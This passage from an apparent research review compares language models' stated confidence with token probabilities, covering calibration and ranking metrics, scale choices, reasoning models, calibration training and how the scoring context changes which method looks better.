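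The second value recovers much of the ranking, although it makes ECE slightly worse. With graded answers, one could replace each stated confidence with the accuracy of the answers that received it, changing 95% to 92.5% and 90% to 63.3%. That would bring the ECE to 0, but the AUROC would stay at 0.687, because answers with an 80% chance of being right would still get the same confidence as answers with a 50% chance.

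### Scales in newer models

Newer models still favour a few round numbers. Dai and Wang found that each of six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, and its three most common made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did. Even so, AUROC averaged 0.74 to 0.88 over three datasets, so a few values can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

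Dai and Wang then changed the scale. They measured how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with meta-d′, which comes from signal detection theory:

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

H is the share of right answers with high confidence, F is the same share for wrong answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones have high confidence, meta-d′ is 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.37. It is 0 if the shares are equal. Some of the results were as follows:

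| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.75 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.52 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| Qwen3, 235B | 1.39 | 1.53 | 1.62 | 1.55 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.48 | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The 0–20 scale was best for every model Dai and Wang tested. But the measure needs a cut-off for "high" confidence, which they set at 0.90 or 0.95 of the range. With the lower cut-off, 95 out of 100 counts as high, while on the 0–10 scale only a 10 does. Part of the difference between scales may come from whether the numbers the models give most often fall above or below the cut-off. The same problem affects their test of a scale from 60 to 100, on which GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell to 1.38. If a model kept answering 95, its answers would no longer count as high, because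 the lower cut-off on that scale is 96.

Unusual ranges give clearer evidence of the models' tendency to choose multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, random choice would give a multiple of five 19% of the time, but the six models gave one 58% to 68% of the time. Qwen3-30B gave a number well outside the range in 21% of its replies.

In the I-CALM study, Zong and colleagues found no such benefit from the 0–20 scale. For GPT-4o mini on free-form questions from PopQA, the ECE was 0.38 with a 0–1 scale and 0.41 with 0–20, 0–100 and percentage scales. They measured calibration rather than separation, so both results can be true. The 0–20 scale is easy to try, but the evidence for it is limited.

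### Wording, and what the number responds to

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant changes in wording affect a model's stated confidence. They gave 11 models ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared only answers with the same meaning. Stated confidence typically varied by one or two percentage points.

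That stability is limited reassurance, because a model that always wrote 95% would be perfectly stable. Xia and colleagues therefore also sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and measured how much more confidence differed between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest. For stated confidence, the extra difference was only 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA, compared with 0.18 and 0.25 for P(True). The models thus stated almost the same confidence in a rare answer as in the answer they usually gave.

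Stated confidence could be useful even if it reflected only the difficulty of the question. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, an estimator that used each question's difficulty but not the answer had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. The real models' stated confidence did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.64 on SciQ and 0.66 on PopQA, and an ECE of 0.61 on PopQA.

The form of the request can affect stated confidence much more than small changes in wording do. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely everyday statements were, before and after giving them one more piece of information. One prompt asked for a single probability, and another asked for five estimates with weights, which Jhang averaged. The second prompt reduced the share of extreme values (at most 5% or at least 95%) in all 15 set-ups, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. Averaging explains some of this reduction,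 since one moderate estimate pulls the mean away from the end of the scale. In most set-ups, the averaged probabilities also responded less to the new information, by up to 13.7 points.

Introducing the information with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" weakened the response by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 set-ups. Jhang measured the models' beliefs about situations, not about their own answers. Because the dataset gives only the direction in which each probability should move, the results show that the format changes the probabilities, but not which format is more accurate.

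### GPT-4o mini on multiple-choice questions

Zong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with letter probability for GPT-4o mini on 7,870 questions from MMLU-Pro. They used five wordings of the prompt and asked each question ten times, taking the most common letter as the answer and the median of each confidence score. The figures below are averages over the five wordings:

| Subject | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, letter | Brier, stated | Brier, letter |
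|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 80.8% | 0.131 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.175 |
| Economics | 74.7% | 0.110 | 0.098 | 0.190 | 0.231 |
| Psychology | 73.8% | 0.187 | 0.229 | 0.220 | 0.247 |
| Mathematics | 73.2% | 0.212 | 0.200 | 0.232 | 0.247 |
| Computer science | 67.7% | 0.255 | 0.282 | 0.269 | 0.292 |
| Physics | 62.7% | 0.297 | 0.293 | 0.296 | 0.306 |
| History | 57.2% | 0.335 | 0.388 | 0.353 | 0.385 |
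| Engineering | 41.4% | 0.479 | 0.323 | 0.461 | 0.452 |
| Law | 39.0% | 0.463 | 0.275 | 0.452 | 0.537 |

In seven subjects, stated confidence and the letter probabilities have expected calibration errors (ECEs) within about 0.05 of each other, and stated confidence has the better Brier score in all but engineering. The prompt's worked examples include reasoning before the answer letter, which may have pushed the letter probabilities towards certainty.

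Letter probability has a much lower ECE in engineering and law, but its ECE and Brier score for law can't both be right. With the ten equal-width bins that Zong and colleagues use, a Brier score of 0.537 requires an ECE of at least 0.31. The lower ECE in engineering is possible, though the Brier scores there are almost equal.

Stated confidence again changed little with difficulty. Its mean fell from about 0.94 in biology to 0.85 in law, while the model's accuracy fell by more than half. The model may have been overconfident at every level of confidence.

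### Reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length state their confidence more accurately. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six such models with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same four base models, most with 32 billion parameters. The prompt asked for one of ten labelled ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. These are results for three pairs on two sets of free-form factual questions, with the reasoning model second in each pair:

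| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.749 | 0.511 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
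| EXAONE Deep | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.763 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.743 |

Higher accuracy can't explain the gains, since all three reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts on NonambigQA. The exceptions to the pattern came from multiple-choice tests, where ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they chose the closest one. Their stated confidence therefore ranked their answers well, but this depended on having the list of options.

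To find which part of the reasoning helps, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on TriviaQA and asked for its confidence again. Keeping only the steps that led straight to the answer raised the ECE from 0.042 to 0.161, about as high as with no reasoning (0.150). Removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence raised it only to 0.063. The useful part therefore seems to be the search for alternatives and the corrections along the way. Removing phrases such as "maybe" raised the ECE to 0.109 but also raised the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. After that edit, the model stated almost only 95% or 65% confidence, and the 95% answers were usually right.

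Non-reasoning models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of such reasoning. GLM-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Making reasoning models think for longer didn't reliably help.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the values clustered near the top of the range even when the answer was wrong.

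The two studies hardly conflict, because Yoon and colleagues show that reasoning models do better than ordinary ones, and Wang and colleagues tested no ordinary models. Yoon and colleagues also found that their reasoning models rarely chose values below 55%. Such high confidence adds little calibration error on TriviaQA, where most answers are right, but it is consistent with the higher ECEs on NonambigQA. The models in the later study are also smaller, and in the earlier study the advantage of reasoning models grew with size.

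Wang and colleagues found that the habit is hard to train away. They used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier penalty, so the best policy is to state the true probability. But the model learns only from values that it tries. The push towards a value is proportional to the probability of writing it, multiplied by how much better its expected reward is than the average.

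Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 in 98% of its attempts and 0.30 in the rest. The expected penalty is 0.633 for writing 0.95 and 0.210 for writing 0.30. The push towards 0.30 is 0.02 × 0.414 = 0.008. If the model wrote the two values equally often, the push would be 0.106, about 13 times stronger.

During the training of Qwen3-8B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, didn't rise. On eight mathematics benchmarks, however, average AUROC rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824 after, so training did improve this separation. The trained model's confidence still varied too little with difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

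Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, a right response gets 0.65 and a wrong one gets 0.15. With this step, the average ECE on the mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.145 to 0.086, and the AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863.

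After this training, finer scales gave better calibration. The ECE was 0.159 with the words "low", "medium" and "high", 0.121 with steps of 0.05, and 0.086 with steps of 0.01. Steps of 0.05 give 21 possible values, as many as the 0–20 scale that suited Dai and Wang's models best, so the best scale may depend on whether a model has learned to use the values in between.

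## Comparing token probabilities and stated confidence on the same answers

Researchers disagree about whether a model's stated confidence or the token probability of its answer is the better guide to correctness. Tian and colleagues usually found stated confidence better calibrated, although they estimated the probabilities by sampling. Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence. Terranova and colleagues found that the probabilities of the answer letters were the best measure on multiple-choice questions, but that stated confidence was better calibrated than the mean token probability of free-form answers.

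Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, found token probability more reliable than stated confidence. They asked four chat models questions from Google searches and had them give a short answer followed by "certain" or "uncertain". They also averaged the log probabilities of the answer's tokens and counted the model as confident if the average was above a cut-off. The table shows the percentage of answers for which each kind of confidence matched the outcome, meaning the model was confident and right or unsure and wrong. The last column gives the same percentage for a rule that marks every answer as uncertain.

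| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token probability | Always "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B | 29.6 | 45.1 | 72.5 | 70.4 |
| Mistral Instruct, 7B | 29.9 | 62.6 | 71.9 | 70.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 40.2 | 51.8 | 65.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.3 | 52.5 | 67.4 | 57.7 |

Token probability beats stated confidence by 9 to 27 points, but the constant rule by only 2 to 10. Ni and colleagues used a fifth of the questions to choose each token-probability cut-off, which let them adjust for the models' low accuracy. They made no such adjustment for stated confidence. Token probability still had the higher rank correlation with correctness, which requires no cut-off, in three of the four models (0.31 to 0.35, against 0.19 to 0.22 for stated confidence). In the fourth, Mistral, stated confidence had the higher correlation.

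Comparison with the constant rule also casts doubt on their conclusion that models judge themselves better on unfamiliar questions. Token probability matched the outcome 68% and 77% of the time when the two GPT-3.5 models had to name a celebrity's parent, and 86% and 88% of the time on the harder task of naming the child of a celebrity's parent. But the models got only 15% and 13% of the harder questions right, so marking every answer uncertain would score 85% and 87%, about one point less than token probability. On the easier questions, the best constant rule scores 55% and 58%, and token probability scored 13 and 19 points higher.

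### When the prompt changes the answer

Many comparisons use one prompt to get a token probability and another to get a stated confidence. Suppose 70% of answers to the first prompt are right, 60% of answers to the second are right, and both measures give every answer 0.80. The ECE is then 0.10 for token probability and 0.20 for stated confidence. Token probability appears to have half the calibration error, although both measures gave identical numbers.

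*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured token probability and stated confidence in seven models, using a different prompt for each measure. On MMLU questions in African languages, the two prompts led to the same option only 73% of the time. Stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561 in these languages, compared with 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal. The gap in the African languages remained on questions where both prompts led to the same option, so different answers can't explain all of it. The difference in prompts may still have contributed to the remaining gap.

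An answer's token probability depends on the text before it, called the scoring context, even if the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 comparisons from 12 studies and found that only 11 specified this context. Six of those used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five used one that did. They selected the studies for a targeted review, so the counts don't show how common each practice is.

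Studies also differ in which text they score. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro and found that hedging words such as "probably", as rated by another model, were a better guide to correctness than token probability or a stated number. They calculated token probability over the whole response, including its brief reasoning, so it depended on how predictable the explanation was as well as on the chosen option.

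### One answer in three contexts

Kim and Kang held the answer fixed. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects, without showing any options. This gave 20 combinations of model and dataset, with 734 to 1,155 answers each. Every model wrote its answer and its confidence together, in response to the prompt from Tian and colleagues. Kim and Kang then computed the length-normalised token probability of that same answer in three contexts:

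| Scoring context | Text before the answer |
|---|---|
| Bare question | The question and "Answer:" in the user's message |
| "Answer:" in the reply | The question in the user's message, and "Answer:" at the start of the reply |
| Original prompt | The request for a guess and its probability, and "Guess:" at the start of the reply |

The answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label are identical in all three, so any change in the comparison must come from the token probability. These are averages over the 20 combinations:

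| Measure | Mean score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token probability, original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |

A researcher would conclude that stated confidence ranks answers better than token probabilities do if the probabilities were computed with the bare question (0.702 against 0.568), but worse if they were computed with the original prompt (0.702 against 0.757).

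The average ECEs for the bare question and the original prompt are nearly equal because large changes in individual combinations cancel out. In a typical combination, the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probability shifted by 0.287, about as much as its average size with the bare question (0.304). The better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations under ECE and in 8 under AUROC, counting only cases in which the 95% intervals exclude a tie in both contexts. Without that requirement, the count remains 8 for ECE but rises to 13 for AUROC.

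### Why the ECE comparison depends on accuracy

A low score suits a model that is usually wrong, and a high score suits one that is usually right. Suppose token probability is always 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, while stated confidence is always 0.85. The ECE is then the distance between each number and the accuracy:

| Accuracy | Token, bare question (0.15) | Token, original prompt (0.73) | Stated (0.85) |
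|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Each measure has the lowest ECE in one row, although none distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Kim and Kang found the same dependence on accuracy in real scores. Where accuracy was above 50%, token probability was better calibrated with the original prompt than with the bare question in 8 of 10 combinations. Where accuracy was below 50%, it was always better calibrated with the bare question.

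Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, report a similar pattern for letter probabilities in five small instruction-tuned models. On MMLU-Pro, where the models answered only 16% to 29% of questions correctly, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.29 to 0.58 higher than that of letter probabilities. On four easier tests, the two ECEs were usually close, or stated confidence had the lower one. Low accuracy only partly explains the gap on MMLU-Pro, because the letter probabilities were also more spread out when the models were uncertain, while stated confidence stayed high.

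The grading rule can affect the comparison in the same way. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with a reference answer, accuracy fell from 49.3% to 38.7% on the three datasets other than TruthfulQA. In the example above, this drop would bring accuracy about 0.11 closer to the bare-question score of 0.15 and move it about 0.11 further from the stated 0.85, shifting the comparison by about 0.21 in favour of token probability. With the original prompt, both scores are above accuracy, so both errors grow equally and the difference between them stays the same. The measured shifts were 0.181 for the bare question and 0.005 for the original prompt.

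### Why rescaling can't explain the change in AUROC

AUROC measures only ranking, so applying a strictly increasing function to the scores can't change it, as *Beyond ECE* (2026) proves. Isotonic regression, a common way to recalibrate scores with a rising step function, can change AUROC because it can give different scores the same value, creating ties.

The rise in AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757 therefore can't come from the token probabilities being higher overall. The original prompt changed how the answers ranked against each other, and the ranking improved in all 20 combinations. Recalibration supports this, because the Brier score was still worse for the bare question (0.196 against 0.170) after Kim and Kang fitted an isotonic correction separately in each context.

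### Which part of the prompt matters

The request for a probability might cause the change by making the model assess its confidence. To test this, Kim and Kang added the parts of the original prompt one at a time and scored the same answers after each version. They also tried starting the reply with "Answer:" and with "Guess:".

| User's message | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" | Mean score, "Answer:" | Mean score, "Guess:" |
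|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| With an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Original prompt without the probability request | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full original prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

The instruction to give only a short guess has the largest effect. When the reply starts with "Guess:", the probability request raises the mean score by 0.069 but barely changes AUROC. When it starts with "Answer:", the same request lowers AUROC by 0.033, so the size of each effect depends on the rest of the prompt.

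A plausible explanation is that a chat model often answers a bare question in a full sentence, so the probability of a short answer depends partly on whether the model would start with the answer. Suppose the model is 95% sure of a single-token answer to one question and 50% sure of a single-token answer to another, but would start with a bare answer 10% of the time on the first and 40% on the second. The token probabilities are then 0.095 and 0.20, so the answer it is more sure of gets the lower probability. An instruction to give only the answer would bring them close to 0.95 and 0.50. Kim and Kang didn't test this explanation.

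Two earlier results are consistent with this. Xia and colleagues tested ten wordings that all asked for the answer alone, and the token probabilities of equivalent answers had an average standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06 across them. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the request for confidence from prompts for tasks with a fixed set of answers. Accuracy didn't change, and in instruction-tuned models none of the tested measures changed significantly.

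The original prompt also has an advantage because it produced the answers. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction. Where the two sets differed, the original answers scored 0.318 higher than the new ones under the original prompt, but 0.016 lower after the bare question. For the new answers, token probability had an AUROC of 0.775 under the instruction that produced them, 0.730 under the original prompt and 0.573 after the bare question. Token probability ranks answers best under the prompt that produced them, but a different prompt that asks for a short answer still works much better than a bare question.

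### With lettered options, the context matters less

Kim and Kang repeated the experiment using the answer options that come with SciQ and MMLU. This time, the context changed the AUROC difference between the methods by only 0.043 on average and never changed which method had the better AUROC. The ECE difference shifted by at most 0.057 for four models, but for Qwen3.5 9B it shifted by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU. The context changed which method had the better ECE in one case where the intervals excluded a tie in both contexts.

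The smaller effect may be partly due to the simpler prompt as well as the answer options. In this test, that prompt already included an instruction to give only one letter, whereas the simpler prompt in the free-form test was just the bare question. When Kim and Kang used the short-guess instruction as the starting point for free-form answers, the AUROC shift was also small (0.050), with no clear flips.

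The two measures can disagree on individual questions even when the comparison between them is stable. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 models on eight tasks with fixed answers and found an average correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and the probability of the chosen option. The correlation is low partly because both measures often cluster near the top of the scale and so vary little.

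### Stated confidence in supplied answers

Kim and Kang also varied the answer the model rated. They put an answer after "Guess:" and had the model write only the probability. On average, a correct reference answer got just 0.056 more stated confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer got more confidence in 32% of the 12,540 pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. Picking the answer with the higher confidence, and choosing at random when they tied, would therefore be right 55% of the time.

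The questions were hard, because each was included only if another model had answered it wrongly. The tested models' accuracy on them was 23.6%. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right, since they were graded by string comparison. On 412 pairs where the dataset itself listed the answer as wrong, the difference was somewhat larger, at 0.083. The models could reject obviously unsuitable answers, giving an average confidence of 0.183 when the proposed answer was the reference answer to an unrelated question.

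The spelling of an answer affected confidence more than its correctness did. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models gave the main form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative, or 0.152 more where the two forms differed. When Kim and Kang used the alternative as the correct answer, the models gave it 0.019 less confidence than the wrong one. When a model had answered correctly, its wording matched the main form in 77% of cases and the alternative in 18%, so the models may give more confidence to the form they would write.

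On questions a model had answered incorrectly, its confidence in its own answer was 0.044 higher than its confidence in another model's wrong answer, and about the same as its confidence in the correct answer. The prompt didn't say where an answer came from, so this preference differs from the effect of attributing an answer to the model or the user.

### Thresholds and what to report

A token-probability threshold works only in the context it was chosen for. For example, a cut-off of 0.50 might work well with the original prompt, where the mean score is 0.732. After a bare question, the mean for the same answers is 0.149, so fewer than a third could reach 0.50 and the system would withhold most of them. Recalibration doesn't carry over either. When Kim and Kang fitted an isotonic correction with the original prompt and applied it to bare-question scores, the Brier score was 0.124 higher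 than with a correction fitted to bare-question scores. Applying the bare-question correction to original-prompt scores raised the Brier score by 0.149 compared with a correction fitted to those scores.

If a model scores its own answer to decide whether to give it, Kim and Kang recommend reading the token probability in the prompt that produced the answer. If the model checks answers from another source, it needs a threshold based on graded answers from that source, because those answers tend to have lower token probabilities than the model's own.

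In their checklist for comparisons, they ask researchers to report the items below. The last two columns show the average change in the difference between stated confidence and token probability when they varied each item. Where a cell gives a range, it covers the results for the bare question and the original prompt.

| Item | What to report | Change in ECE difference | Change in AUROC difference |
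|---|---|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and settings that produced the answer | – | – |
| Scored answer | That the token probability and the grade refer to the model's own answer | 0.054–0.224 | 0.061–0.093 |
| Scoring context | The full text before the answer, including the chat template | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Combining tokens | For example, the geometric mean or the first token alone | 0.054–0.060 | 0.026–0.070 |
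| Grading | The rule for a correct answer, and the answer format | 0.005–0.181 | 0.027–0.033 |
| Metrics | A ranking measure such as AUROC as well as ECE | – | – |
| ECE method | The estimator and its bins | 0.004–0.027 | – |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for the difference between the two methods | – | – |
| Supplied answers | Their source and exact wording | – | – |

Token probability can look better than it is if a researcher scores the reference answer instead of the model's own. With the original prompt, this mistake raises AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783, but the score then contains information from the answer key, which a user wouldn't have.

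The list should also include whether letter probabilities are rescaled and how unreadable replies are scored. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that rescaling letter probabilities to add up to 1 changed the ECE by 0.149 on average, or by 0.114 when they used one consistent rule to identify the model's answer. They also found that, under one wording of the question, Mistral 7B almost never gave a readable confidence on three of five datasets. They left unreadable replies out of the ECE, whereas *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) counts them as wrong answers with full confidence. If a model is overconfident throughout, with an ECE of 0.20 on readable replies, and 10% of its replies are unreadable, counting those replies as wrong with full confidence raises its ECE to 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28.

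### Other models and longer answers

The effect of context also appears in larger models and in base models. Kim and Kang found shifts at least as large as those in the main experiment in Qwen2.5 14B, 32B and 72B and in Ministral 3 14B. In base models, the shift measured by ECE was about half as large (0.140), and the original prompt improved the ranking in only 9 of 20 combinations. However, three of the five base models followed the requested format so rarely that Kim and Kang could use only 12% to 37% of their answers.

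All the answers were short and in English, and the models didn't reason before answering. Kim and Kang tested no closed models, used essentially one prompt for stated confidence and graded answers by comparing strings. For longer texts, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that scores based on token probabilities beat stated confidence on calibration and ranking. But Terranova and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated for free-form answers, so token probabilities may not be better for every kind of free-form task.
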